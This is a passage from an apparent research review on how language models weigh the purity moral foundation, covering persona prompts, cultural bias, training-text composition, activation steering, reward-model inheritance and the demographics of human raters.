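*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) gives a more favourable picture, using somewhat newer models. Dillion, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B to estimate average answers to 36 survey questions about family life and gender roles in 32 countries. These topics are close to the sexual side of purity, though the survey doesn't measure purity itself. The human data came from nationally representative samples, which are better than samples of online volunteers. The results appeared after the models' training ended, so the models could not have memorized them.

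Across all country-question pairs, GPT-4.1's estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.60 and Llama's at 0.50. GPT-4.1's typical error was about two-thirds of a scale point. On average, neither model's estimates were much too high or too low. GPT-4.1's estimates averaged 2.94, compared with 2.86 for people's answers.

A correlation of 0.60 may not reflect much knowledge of particular countries. Some statements attract more agreement than others almost everywhere, so a model could do well by predicting only which statements are popular, without distinguishing Japan from Sweden. When Dillion and colleagues pooled the countries, so that only differences between questions remained, GPT-4.1's correlation was 0.68, higher than the 0.60 that includes national differences.

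The errors also don't follow a simple split between Western and non-Western countries. GPT-4.1 was most accurate for the United States, Italy, Hungary, Sweden and Germany, and least accurate for Denmark, Taiwan, France, Greece and Japan. Llama did well on India and South Africa. But the survey included only one Sub-Saharan country, South Africa, and one Middle Eastern country, Israel, so these results can't overturn Zewail and colleagues' findings for the regions where they found the largest errors.

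Accuracy also depends on how researchers phrase the request. A common method is to ask a model the same question hundreds of times and treat the spread of its answers as the spread of human opinion. Dillion and colleagues tested this method on 144 moral scenarios that 727 Americans had rated, and it was among the worst they compared. The models generally did better when asked directly what share of people would choose each answer, or how widely the answers would vary. A model can therefore contain information about moral disagreement that doesn't show up in its repeated answers. The best phrasing differed between models, and Qwen3-32B gave usable shares for only 81 of the scenarios.

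### Writing as a liberal or a conservative

A persona prompt has a model answer as a certain kind of person instead of describing that person from outside. *Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022), an early test of this method, examined the reasons models give for moral verdicts. Simmons gave 3,000 short scenarios to four models from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT families and told them to write as a liberal or a conservative. The prompt also stated whether the act was moral or immoral, so the political label could change only the justification.

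Simmons counted words linked to each foundation, using three published dictionaries, and calculated each foundation's share of the moral vocabulary:

share of purity = purity words ÷ words for all five foundations

If a justification contains four moral words and one concerns purity, purity's share of the moral words is 25%. The effect of the persona is the difference in this share between the liberal and conservative versions of the same prompt, averaged over thousands of prompts.

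Most differences matched the predictions of moral foundations theory, with more care and fairness words for liberals and more loyalty, authority and purity words for conservatives. Of the 60 combinations of model, foundation and dictionary, 11 ran opposite to the prediction, all by less than one percentage point. The conservative label raised purity more than any other foundation in the GPT-3 and OPT families, but raised authority most in GPT-3.5. Larger OPT models generally followed the expected pattern more closely, and the purity effect appeared in every OPT model with at least 6.7 billion parameters.

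These models had evidently learned to associate American conservatism with purity, but word counts can't show whether conservatives would accept their justifications. "Pure" and "filthy" count the same, and a text can contain many religious words and still misrepresent the religion. Simmons also had no matching texts by real liberals and conservatives, so the study shows the direction of the difference but not whether its size was realistic. In a separate comparison, one GPT-3.5 model's use of moral words generally differed from the human consensus more than individual people's did.

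More recent assistants show the same pattern. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) gave personas to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Conservative personas put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal ones put more on care and fairness. Political labels produced the clearest differences of any trait tested. Some or all of the differences by age, social class and country were not statistically significant. Among real people, concern for purity varies greatly between countries, so a persona's nationality should have mattered.

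### How far personas move purity scores

Besides collecting the default scores of 15 models, Costa and colleagues had each model answer the MFQ-30 as each of 100 characters from an existing collection, ten times per question. To measure what they call moral susceptibility, they averaged each character's ten answers to a question, calculated the standard deviation of those averages across the 100 characters, and averaged the results over the questions. On the 0-to-5 scale, susceptibility ranged from 0.66 to 1.04.

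Chance variation can't explain most of this movement. When models answered the same question as the same character repeatedly, at a low temperature, the typical standard deviation was about 0.3 for the least consistent models and about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Purity scores shifted a lot in some models. Authority and purity accounted for a relatively large share of the Gemini and DeepSeek models' susceptibility. Playing one character raised both scores well above the models' average default profile, while playing another lowered the scores for every foundation, especially loyalty, authority and purity. Because the characters were invented, there are no human scores to show whether the answers suited them.

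*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* generated 93,312 personas, one for every combination of ten cultural traits such as religiosity, national pride and trust. The researchers had the open model gpt-oss-20B answer survey questions as each persona and placed the results on a map of world cultures. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. Some of the questions behind the map overlap with purity, including those about the importance of God and whether abortion and homosexuality are justifiable.

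Without a persona, the model fell in the secular, self-expressive quadrant. With personas, its answers spread far beyond the positions of real countries. This doesn't necessarily mean the model exaggerated, because country positions are averages, and individuals vary more than averages do. The persona set also represents every combination of traits equally, including some that few real people have. Persona prompts can produce strongly religious and traditional answers, but this result doesn't show how well those answers represent actual believers.

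### From purity to politics

A model told that someone cares about purity may infer things about that person's politics. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, measured this in 12 models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and several small open ones. They presented the MFQ-30's six purity items with answers that either endorsed or rejected purity, then had the model take the Political Compass Test. This online test uses 62 propositions to place respondents on two axes from −10 to +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from socially libertarian to authoritarian.

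The researchers varied the role the model played. The table shows the average difference between endorsing and rejecting purity. Positive numbers indicate shifts towards the authoritarian end or the economic right.

| What the prompt told the model | Social shift | Economic shift |
|---|---|---|
| The purity answers describe the model's own morality | 4.83 | 0.61 |
| The answers belong to another person, whose responses it must predict | 5.31 | 0.03 |
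| The answers belong to a voter it wants to attract | 7.09 | 1.15 |
| It strongly endorses or rejects purity, with no answers supplied | 7.17 | 0.76 |

Endorsing purity moved the models' answers a long way towards social authoritarianism and hardly at all on economics. Some of the social shift is only consistency, since the test includes propositions about religion and sex, and someone who has just endorsed chastity should answer those accordingly. The contrast is also extreme, because it compares a respondent who agrees with every purity item to one who disagrees with all of them, and few real people do either.

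The models shifted more when they had to attract a voter with these purity views than when the prompt presented those views as the models' own. The bare label also produced a larger shift than the six specific answers. The word "strongly" may explain part of that difference, but a label also leaves the model to infer the person's other traits from whatever its training associates with purity.

Nobody gave the same test to people under comparable conditions, so Yuan and colleagues' figures can't show how much of the shift is excessive. There is some reason to suspect that part of it is. In the 19-nation survey by Atari and colleagues, purity was closely linked to religion but did little to improve predictions of people's politics beyond the other foundations. The comparison is loose because that survey used a single political scale rather than a separate social one. Still, a model could easily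 give a devout user who mentions modesty or dietary law answers tailored to an authoritarian.

### Likeness or caricature

People exaggerate one another's moral differences too. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) asked Americans to complete the Moral Foundations Questionnaire either for themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. Participants of all political views got the direction of the differences right but overstated their size. Models learn from text that such people wrote, so it would not be surprising if they exaggerated the differences as well.

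One way to check for it is to divide the difference between a model's two political personas by the difference between the real groups:

exaggeration = (conservative persona − liberal persona) ÷ (real conservatives − real liberals)

A result of 1 means the personas differ as much as the real groups do, a result above 1 means the model exaggerates the difference, and a result below 1 means it makes the groups too similar. The figures from Smith-Vaniz and colleagues imply that real conservatives scored 1.05 points above liberals on the purity statements in their comparison. A model whose conservative persona scored 2.1 points above its liberal one would double the real difference.

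Neither Simmons nor Costa and colleagues provide the purity data this calculation needs. The clearest evidence of political caricature comes from a study on a different subject. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another. People made similar choices whatever their politics, but GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 became polarized when given a political persona, and some of their preferences reversed. The conservative persona tended to favour people of higher social status, while the progressive persona tended to favour people of lower status.

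Models can also shift too little. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which researchers could steer several models towards liberal or conservative values only to a limited degree. Personas usually shift purity in the right direction, but the size of the shift is unreliable. Political labels may exaggerate real differences, while estimates for different nations understate them. Andersen and Dichas's Norwegian persona is the closest match to a surveyed population so far, though its call for moderate views may explain much of the match.

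### Telling a model whom it is serving

The simplest remedy for a low default purity score is to state the user's nationality in the prompt. Haslett and colleagues tested a version of this on ten American and ten Chinese models, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They prompted the models in Chinese and English, told them that they were from China or the United States, and had them complete the MFQ-2 and answer World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as abortion, divorce and euthanasia are ever justifiable. They then compared the answers with those of people from both countries.

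All 20 models resembled Americans more than Chinese people on both surveys. The researchers removed each respondent's general tendency to give high or low ratings, then measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns of answers match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. Matching the persona to the human group raised similarity by only about 0.04, as did matching the language.

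On the MFQ-2, each of these changes added less than 0.02. Part of the American advantage there may come from greater variety among the Chinese participants, because even their average was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. But all 20 models had a substantially larger American advantage than that average did. Haslett and colleagues combined all six foundations in these comparisons, so a persona could have changed purity more than the totals suggest.

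Naming a country in the prompt often reduces a model's cultural bias. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an evaluation of 107 countries in which this worked for roughly 71% to 81% of them and failed for the rest. A developer relying on this method would need to know for which countries it fails.

More personal detail doesn't solve the problem either. Dillion and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 the sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and place of residence of 16,000 survey participants, and had it answer the family questions as each of them. Its answers correlated with the participants' answers at 0.28, and the typical error was nearly 1.4 scale points. Much of this error is unavoidable, because people who share all these characteristics still disagree. The predictions were most accurate for Iceland, Germany, the Netherlands,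 Norway and Sweden, and least accurate for South Africa, the Philippines, Thailand, Slovenia and India.

Llama's estimates of the national average for India and South Africa were among its best. But a model that is roughly right about a country can still be wrong about the person it is talking to. Many Indians care little about purity and many Swedes care a great deal, so an assistant that adjusted its advice to the user's nationality would misjudge these people.

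Specific information should work better than a label. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, a study of 125 countries, found that the models' accuracy depended almost entirely on a single figure supplied in the prompt, not on detailed knowledge of each country. Climate opinion is far from purity, but a user could easily apply the same approach by telling an assistant that their family avoids certain foods during mourning, or that they want advice consistent with remaining chaste until marriage. The assistant would then need to guess less about the user's religion and would have less reason to guess about their politics.

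The user has to volunteer that information, or the assistant has to recognize that it should ask. Dillion and colleagues found that models could predict fairly well how much people would disagree about a question, but the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to the accuracy of their estimates. An assistant may therefore misdescribe a community's purity rules without expressing any doubt.

Giving a model a persona might correct its questionnaire score without improving its advice, as Song and colleagues' results on values questionnaires suggest. Researchers therefore need to test the effect of personas on the advice itself, preferably by having religious users judge whether the assistant took their commitments into account.

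## How much comes from the training text

A language model might give purity little weight because the people who wrote its training text do. English-speaking countries produce a large share of the text on the web, and educated and secular people may write a disproportionate amount of it. If these writers care less about purity than most people do, a model that learns to predict their text may also learn to give purity less weight.

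### What the hypothesis predicts

In its simplest form, the hypothesis treats a model's purity score as an average over the groups who wrote its text, with each group counted in proportion to how much it wrote:

P = Σ s_g · μ_g

Here s_g is the share of the text that group g wrote, and μ_g is that group's average purity score. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages in the international survey by Atari and colleagues are 2.45 for people with no religion, 3.21 for Christians and 3.94 for Muslims. Suppose people with no religion wrote 60% of the text, Christians 35% and Muslims 5%. The model's expected score would then be 1.47 + 1.12 + 0.20 = 2.79. If each group had written a third, it would be 3.20.

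If models give purity less weight than people do because of their training text, base models should already show this gap, since they have learned from text alone. The gap should also vary with the languages and writers in that text. For example, a model trained mostly on Arabic should score higher on purity than one trained mostly on English. The hypothesis would be less plausible if base models matched people and the gap appeared only after post-training, or if models trained on very different text all had the same gap.

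GPT-4.1's scores are hard to explain as a weighted average of the writers' scores. A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so even a corpus written entirely by people with no religion would give a purity score of 2.45, and GPT-4.1 scored about 2.1. Some groups, such as secular graduates in Western cities, may score that low, but GPT-4.1 also scored 5.0 on care, the highest possible score, and it is hard to imagine a large group of people averaging that. Part of the high care score could come from how the model answers. If 5 is the most common answer among the writers, a model that always gives its likeliest answer will answer 5, even if only 40% of them would have chosen it.

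### Who writes the text

Developers disclose little about their training text, so there is little direct evidence of who writes it. *MEXA* (2024) notes that developers rarely document the mix of languages in full. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open collection of training text, says its researchers know "next to nothing" about the data used for Claude.

Llama 2, an older model from Meta, is one of the better-documented cases. According to *Llama 2* (2023), 89.70% of its training text was in English. Another 8.38% was in no identifiable language, partly because it included computer code, and German came next at 0.17%. Arabic, Hindi, Turkish and Farsi are missing from Meta's list of every language found in more than 0.005% of the documents. Almost all of what Llama 2 learned about morality in Egypt or Saudi Arabia therefore came from English text.

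Public collections show similar imbalances. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that C4, a widely used English collection, leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news. C4's multilingual version has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and only 600,000 of Javanese, a language with tens of millions of speakers, most of them Muslim.

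English text can come from anywhere, so language alone doesn't show where the writers live. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an English page describing their creator. It linked 63% of the sites to a country, most of them to the United States or the United Kingdom. About three-quarters of all the sites belonged to organizations rather than individuals. Much of this text presumably sells or explains something, so a model may learn its moral views from a small part of the web whose writers differ from the rest.

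Developers then discard pages that look badly written or don't seem to be in English. Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters of this kind. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Several also removed slightly more pages by people in less prestigious occupations. In the early story studies by Haidt and colleagues, people of lower social class were more likely to treat harmless offences as moral wrongs, so losing their pages might lower a model's purity score a little.

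Religious pages did unexpectedly well. When Lucy and colleagues kept only each filter's highest-scoring tenth of pages, sites about God and church rose from 1.7% of the total to 3.3% under a filter that favours text resembling Wikipedia, and to 3.6% under a filter for English. People who called themselves Christians, Catholics or missionaries also did well under the English filter. The 1.7% doesn't measure how much of the web is religious, because the researchers grouped the sites by topic with a method that makes the groups similar in size. But the result doesn't support the idea that filtering makes the text more secular.

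Evidence on the writers' own religion is weaker still. In Llama 2's training text, 7.93% of documents contained a term for religious identity. Of those documents, 33.2% contained "christian", 15.4% "catholic" and 13.0% "jewish", while "muslim" was not among the five most common terms. These figures count mentions, so they don't distinguish a religion's followers from its critics. OpenAI noticed a similar Christian slant in its early model GPT-2, and suggested in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the model's training text might contain more about Christianity than about other religions.

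In many smaller languages, much of the text is religious. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a collection covering 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 1,320 of them, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. *Modeling the Sacred* (2024) gives other examples, including a collection from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website with about 100,000 sentences in each of 300 languages. A model could learn a lot about ritual cleanliness and chastity from such sources.

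But these languages make up very little of a large model's training text. *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (2022) also warns that religious text in a language sometimes comes from a religion that is not the main one among its speakers, and so may not match their norms. A model trained on missionaries' Bible translations in the language of a mostly Muslim or Buddhist community would learn about purity from a religion that most of the community doesn't follow.

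The training text's English and Western slant is well established, at least for the collections researchers can inspect, but its secular slant is mostly an assumption. Much of the text comes from the United States, which has many devout Christians, and they write web pages too.

### Does the gap follow the language mix?

Haslett and colleagues tested ten Chinese and ten American models, and all twenty were closer to Americans than to Chinese people. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis that the language mix of the training text determines a model's moral weights, since Chinese models should then resemble Chinese people more than American models do. The evidence is weak because Chinese developers may also train on large amounts of English text, and because the comparison combined purity with the other foundations.

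Aksoy's finding that three of four models scored lower on purity in non-Western languages also fits the hypothesis poorly, since people tend to show the opposite pattern. But changing the language of the prompt doesn't change what the model was trained on. A model might learn Arabic grammar from Arabic text and most of its patterns of moral judgment from English text. The OpenAI models' large errors about people in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa fit the hypothesis better, since training data contains little text from those regions.

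The two NorMistral models, which specialize in Norwegian, might have been a useful comparison, but both failed Andersen and Dichas's attention check. Finished models from different companies differ in too many ways other than their training text, so a cleaner experiment would train two base models of the same design on equal amounts of text, one on mostly secular sources and the other on mostly religious ones, and measure purity in both before any post-training.

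### Whose opinions base models resemble

General opinion surveys provide some evidence about base models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared models' answers with those of American religious groups. The table shows the results for davinci, an early OpenAI base model, and for a later model with post-training. A score of 1 would mean that the model's answers had the same distribution as the group's.

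| Religious group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Catholic | 0.792 | 0.701 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.789 | 0.699 |
| Protestant | 0.787 | 0.694 |
| Muslim | 0.774 | 0.696 |
| Agnostic | 0.767 | 0.716 |
| Atheist | 0.759 | 0.713 |

The base model was closer to Catholics and Protestants than to atheists, while the post-trained model was closer to atheists and agnostics. If purity followed the same pattern, the main cause would be post-training rather than the training text. An intermediate version, text-davinci-001, was about equally close to Protestants and atheists, so post-training doesn't always produce the shift.

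The differences are small, however, and the survey covers opinions in general. The base model was also closer than the post-trained one to every group in the table, which could happen if it spread its answers almost evenly over the options. Such a model will be moderately close to every group, and closest to groups whose members disagree among themselves. Protestants and Catholics are large and varied groups, so this may be why the base model resembled them.

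### Finding purity inside a model

A base model continues text rather than answering questions, which makes its questionnaire scores hard to trust. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at how models represent purity internally. They studied seven base models and their post-trained versions: two sizes of Llama 3.1, three of Qwen2.5, and one model each from the Qwen3 and Mistral families. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training.

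The researchers began with the Moral Foundations Vignettes and had GPT-5 mini write more scenes in the same style until they had more than 200 for each foundation. They did the same for the acts in the set that are merely odd, which they label social norms. People rated the original and new scenes about equally wrong, at 3.45 and 3.31 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Each model then read every scene, and the researchers recorded its activations at the last token, layer by layer. The direction for purity in a layer is a difference between two averages:

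v = (mean activations for purity scenes) − (mean activations for social-norm scenes)

They scaled v to a length of 1. Real models have thousands of activations per token, but this example uses two. If purity scenes average (3, 1) and social-norm scenes average (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0), which scales to (1, 0). To score a new text, the researchers multiplied each of its activations by the matching number in v and added the results. A text with activations (2.5, 4) would score 2.5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.5.

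The scenes might share some quirk of style, so Yu and colleagues checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They measured how far apart the scores of purity posts and non-moral posts lay:

separability = W₁ / σ

W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance the scores in one set would have to move to match the other set, and σ is the typical spread of scores within a set. A value of 0 means the two sets are identical.

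All five foundations were separable in all seven base models, with values from 0.16 to 0.71. The highest value was for purity in Qwen2.5-7B. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, 0.71 means that a random purity post would outscore a random non-moral post about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Across the base models, though, authority had the highest median, at 0.39, and loyalty the lowest, at 0.24.

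These figures are best cases, because Yu and colleagues took each one from the layer where that foundation was easiest to separate. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the expected order was reversed in a third of layers on average across the foundations, and purity posts scored lower than non-moral ones near the end of the network.

Purity was also separate from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the distance between purity and authority was 0.82, compared with 0.07 between loyalty and authority, although all three are binding foundations. Yu and colleagues say the separation between foundations supports the view that morality has several distinct parts rather than one based on harm. But purity scenes often involve corpses, sex or bodily fluids, so a model could distinguish them from scenes about disobedient employees by topic alone.

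The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features, to see what kinds of text the directions respond to. They ran 50,000 web documents through four of the models, had GPT-5.1 describe the text that activated each feature most, and had people check the descriptions. Only four of the listed features concerned purity, all in the two Llama models. In the base model, one responded to Christian moral teaching for children and another to warnings that chemicals in air, water and food poison the body. The post-trained model had one for the lives of pious women and one for health and immunity. The sample was small, but it suggests that these models learn about purity partly from religious writing and partly from health advice.

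### What post-training changes

Post-training affected purity unevenly. Its separability rose by 0.25 in Mistral 7B, but in Qwen2.5-7B separability fell for all five foundations, by between 0.09 and 0.34. In Llama 3.1 8B, care rose the most, by 0.35, while no foundation changed by more than 0.14 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The rise in Mistral is evidence against the idea that post-training generally erases the concept of purity, since that should have made purity harder to separate in every family.

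Yu and colleagues then tested whether the directions affect answers. They steered each model forward and backward along v while it answered the MFQ-2, with pushes of at most 20% of the activations' usual size. Foundation scores rose and fell roughly linearly with the push in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, including purity in all 14 models. In the 11 models that also took a test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by no more than 2.25 percentage points, so the pushes didn't change the scores simply by damaging the models.

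The effects were modest, however. The reported slope for Llama 3.1 8B, apparently an average over the foundations, was 0.41 before post-training and 1.42 after. The strongest push would therefore have raised a score by about 0.08 points before post-training and 0.28 after, on a scale where Egypt and Ireland differ by 1.68 on purity. Mistral's slope rose even more, from 0.13 to 2.62, but post-training made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive.

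The 68 successes are also less impressive than they seem, because the researchers tried every layer and kept the one that responded best. They report only how each push affected the foundation it targeted, so it is unclear whether a push towards purity also raised loyalty and authority. Andersen and Dichas saw that kind of spillover when they pushed Gemma 4 towards loyalty.

### Why a clear concept may carry little weight

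Separability, like accuracy on Yan and colleagues' picture benchmark, measures recognition rather than weight. Suppose a model rates how wrong an act is, from 0 to 4, by adding up what it detects:

wrongness = w_care · c + w_purity · p

Here c and p are how strongly the act registers as harmful and as impure, and the two w's are their weights. Suppose c is 0.1 and p is 0.9 for the family eating its dead dog. A model with a weight of 3 on both would rate the act 0.3 + 2.7 = 3.0. A model with a weight of 3 on c and 0.5 on p would rate it 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75. The two models could still have the same separability, because they detect the impurity equally well.

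Training a model to predict text especially rewards detecting purity concerns. A model needs the concept of purity as much to continue a comedian's mockery of a sermon on chastity as to continue the sermon itself. Secular arguments against purity rules could therefore teach a model a clear concept of purity along with a low regard for it.

The steering results come closer to measuring how much weight the models give purity, because they show how much answers change when the internal signal grows stronger. But a default score also depends on where the answers start. Yu and colleagues report how far the MFQ-2 scores moved but not the scores before steering, so their results can't show whether the base models already underweighted purity or post-training widened the gap. They do show that the concept comes from the training text, but that is consistent with any explanation of the gap.

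### What reward models inherit

For the training text to explain an assistant's low purity score, the weights that a base model learns must also survive post-training. In the usual mathematical account of training with a reward model, they partly do. The assistant's probability of giving answer y to prompt x is

π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

where π_base is the base model's probability, r is the reward, β sets how much the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 20% to an answer that takes purity seriously and 80% to one that dismisses it. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the assistant keeps the same split. To make them equally likely, the reward for the first answer would have to be higher by enough to make exp(β · Δr) equal 4, where Δr is the difference in reward. When raters have no preference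 about purity, the base model's habits pass straight through.

The base model can also affect the reward, because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. Each model scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The words came from published dictionaries that sort vocabulary by moral concern.

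Reward models built on Gemma ranked words for purity, care and loyalty higher than reward models built on Llama did, while the Llama group ranked words for authority and fairness higher. How highly a reward model ranks words for purity may therefore depend partly on which language model its developer started from.

The purity result is ambiguous. The researchers also asked for the worst thing ever, and a model that valued purity more should rank purity words lower as answers to that question. The Gemma group ranked care words lower than the Llama group did, but it again ranked purity words higher. Gemma's reward models may simply give higher scores to religious vocabulary, whether the question calls for something good or bad.

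Christian and colleagues traced a different contrast back to the base models. Reward models built on Llama favoured words for agency (individual achievement and independence), such as "freedom", while those built on Gemma favoured words for communion (close relationships), such as "love". The same contrast appeared in the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma base models gave to these words before any post-training.

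The researchers then trained their own reward models from post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama, using identical settings and the same preference judgements. With about 77,000 judgements, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs with a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 judgements to remove most of the gap. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after that much training.

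These controlled runs tracked only agency and communion, so they apply to purity only by analogy. If purity behaves similarly, a low weight learned from text could persist after tens of thousands of human judgements, especially if few of them concern purity. But the runs compare models only with one another, so they can't show that either family underweights purity relative to people. Christian and colleagues also didn't vary the text that the base models learned from. Gemma and Llama differ in design and training method as well as in their text, and any of these differences could have produced the contrast.

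## How much comes from post-training and human raters

The base model leaves post-training plenty of room to change a model's values. In earlier work that Christian and colleagues build on, the choice of base model accounted for just over a quarter of the variation in how ten reward models ranked words, so most of the variation came from other sources.

Post-training could lower a model's purity score in several ways. The raters may care little about purity. Developers may instruct them to reward other things, so that even a devout rater picks the answer that ignores purity. Or developers may train against violence, prejudice and dangerous advice without ever thinking about purity. It matters which is true, because hiring more religious raters would change little if the instructions kept their religion out of the ratings.

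### Where the raters come from

One of the few groups of raters that a developer has described doesn't fit the simple explanation for low purity scores, that most raters were secular Westerners. OpenAI hired contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and surveyed them for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Of the 19 who replied, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and no other nationality exceeded 5%. The raters for an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be White and American, but 30% of those surveyed were Filipino.

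Atari and colleagues did not survey the Philippines or Bangladesh, but most Filipinos are Christian and most Bangladeshis are Muslim, and both religious groups scored well above people with no religion on purity in the international survey. The InstructGPT raters may have scored lower than other people in their countries, since about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Even so, their nationalities are no reason to expect unusually low purity scores.

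Nineteen voluntary replies from 2022 don't show who rates answers today. Research datasets often rely on Western raters, because academics recruit through online panels in rich countries. Human raters also matter less than they did. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that language models make a growing share of the comparisons, and that a trait in the judging model's answers can pass into the model it helps to train. A low regard for purity could spread from model to model this way, even if no human rater shared it.

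### Do raters who value purity judge differently?

Even if raters differ in how much they value purity, this affects a model only if it changes their ratings. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, tested whether the two are linked. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries across eight regions to each rate the offensiveness of 35 English social media comments, plus five harmless ones as an attention check, and then fill in the MFQ-2.

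Participants from the Arab countries gave the highest average offensiveness rating, 1.19 on a scale that starts at 0, and those from Oceania and from China and its neighbours gave the lowest, 0.80. The regional differences remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender or social status, and when they gave participants a definition of extremely offensive language.

Care and purity mediated part of these regional differences. People in some regions value purity more, and people who value purity more tend to find the comments more offensive. But the effect of purity was small. Offensiveness ratings were 0.05 higher for each point a participant scored above their country's average on purity, compared with 0.14 for care. The ratings of two people from the same country with purity scores of 2 and 4 would therefore differ by about 0.10, roughly a quarter of the gap between the Arab countries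 and Oceania.

Country averages for purity had no statistically detectable effect on how people rated comments, and nationality in general predicted ratings poorly. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) similarly found that, in most of its datasets, raters' demographic details did little to improve predictions of their judgements, whereas examples of their earlier ratings helped. Recruiting by nationality is therefore an unreliable way to find raters with a particular moral outlook.

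Purity may have had a small effect partly because of the comments used. Most were ambiguous or concerned social groups, and people can object to an insult without thinking of chastity or contamination. Purity might matter more if raters compared answers about premarital sex or the treatment of a corpse.

### Whose judgements do existing labels match?

In a third study, Davani and colleagues compared their participants' ratings with the toxicity labels that came with the comments, from Google's sister company Jigsaw, and with the scores of Perspective API, a commercial tool that detects toxic language. If both the labels and the scores mainly matched the ratings of participants who scored low on purity, that would be evidence that the data developers use for safety training is biased against purity.

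The results don't show whether they did. Perspective API's agreement with participants rose by 0.027 for each extra point they scored on care. The researchers included participants' moral values in the same analysis but report no effect for purity. They compared the Jigsaw labels with participants only by region.

The regional results count against a simple Western bias. Perspective API's scores correlated most strongly with the majority ratings from Latin America and the Arab countries, and least with those from Oceania and from China and its neighbours. Davani and colleagues suspect that this reflects the many crowd workers who live in the Global South. The pattern does not show that the tool favours purity, because Arab participants differ from New Zealanders in many ways besides their views on purity.

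*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) used the same data to examine whether people with similar morals give similar ratings. It sorted the participants into six clusters by their scores on all six foundations. The cluster with the highest scores on every foundation came mostly from India and Singapore, Sub-Saharan Africa, and the Arab countries. The cluster with the lowest scores came mostly from Western Europe, Oceania, and China and its neighbours.

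They then divided the agreement within each group by the group's agreement with outsiders. A value above 1 means members agree with one another more than with outsiders.

| Grouping | Range of values | Groups significantly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight regions | 1.00 to 1.36 | 6 |
| Six moral clusters | 0.75 to 1.46 | 1 |

Regions generally had more distinctive views than moral clusters did. People in the cluster with the lowest moral scores agreed less with one another than with outsiders, at 0.75. The clusters combine all six foundations, so the effect of purity can't be separated out, but there is no sign here that sharing a moral profile leads people to give similar ratings.

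One comment shows why the link may be weak. Its writer asked whether growing support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most raters in the Arab countries and in North America called it offensive, while most in Sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe did not. A devout rater might object to hearing that people support adultery, and a secular one to the condemnation of gay couples. Both would label the comment offensive, so training a model on the labels would not teach it which rater cared about purity.

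### What happens when researchers change the raters

Comparing finished models, such as DaVinci2 and DaVinci3, can't isolate the effect of raters, because developers change several things between versions. A few experiments have instead trained otherwise identical models on feedback from different people. None measured purity, but they show roughly how much the choice of raters can matter.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate model answers to prompts about gender. Conservatives rated the same answers about 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did. The researchers then trained separate versions of seven models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness, and used GPT-4o mini to score the results. The versions trained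 on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness, a small difference, and were no more or less toxic, a quality that was not part of the training.

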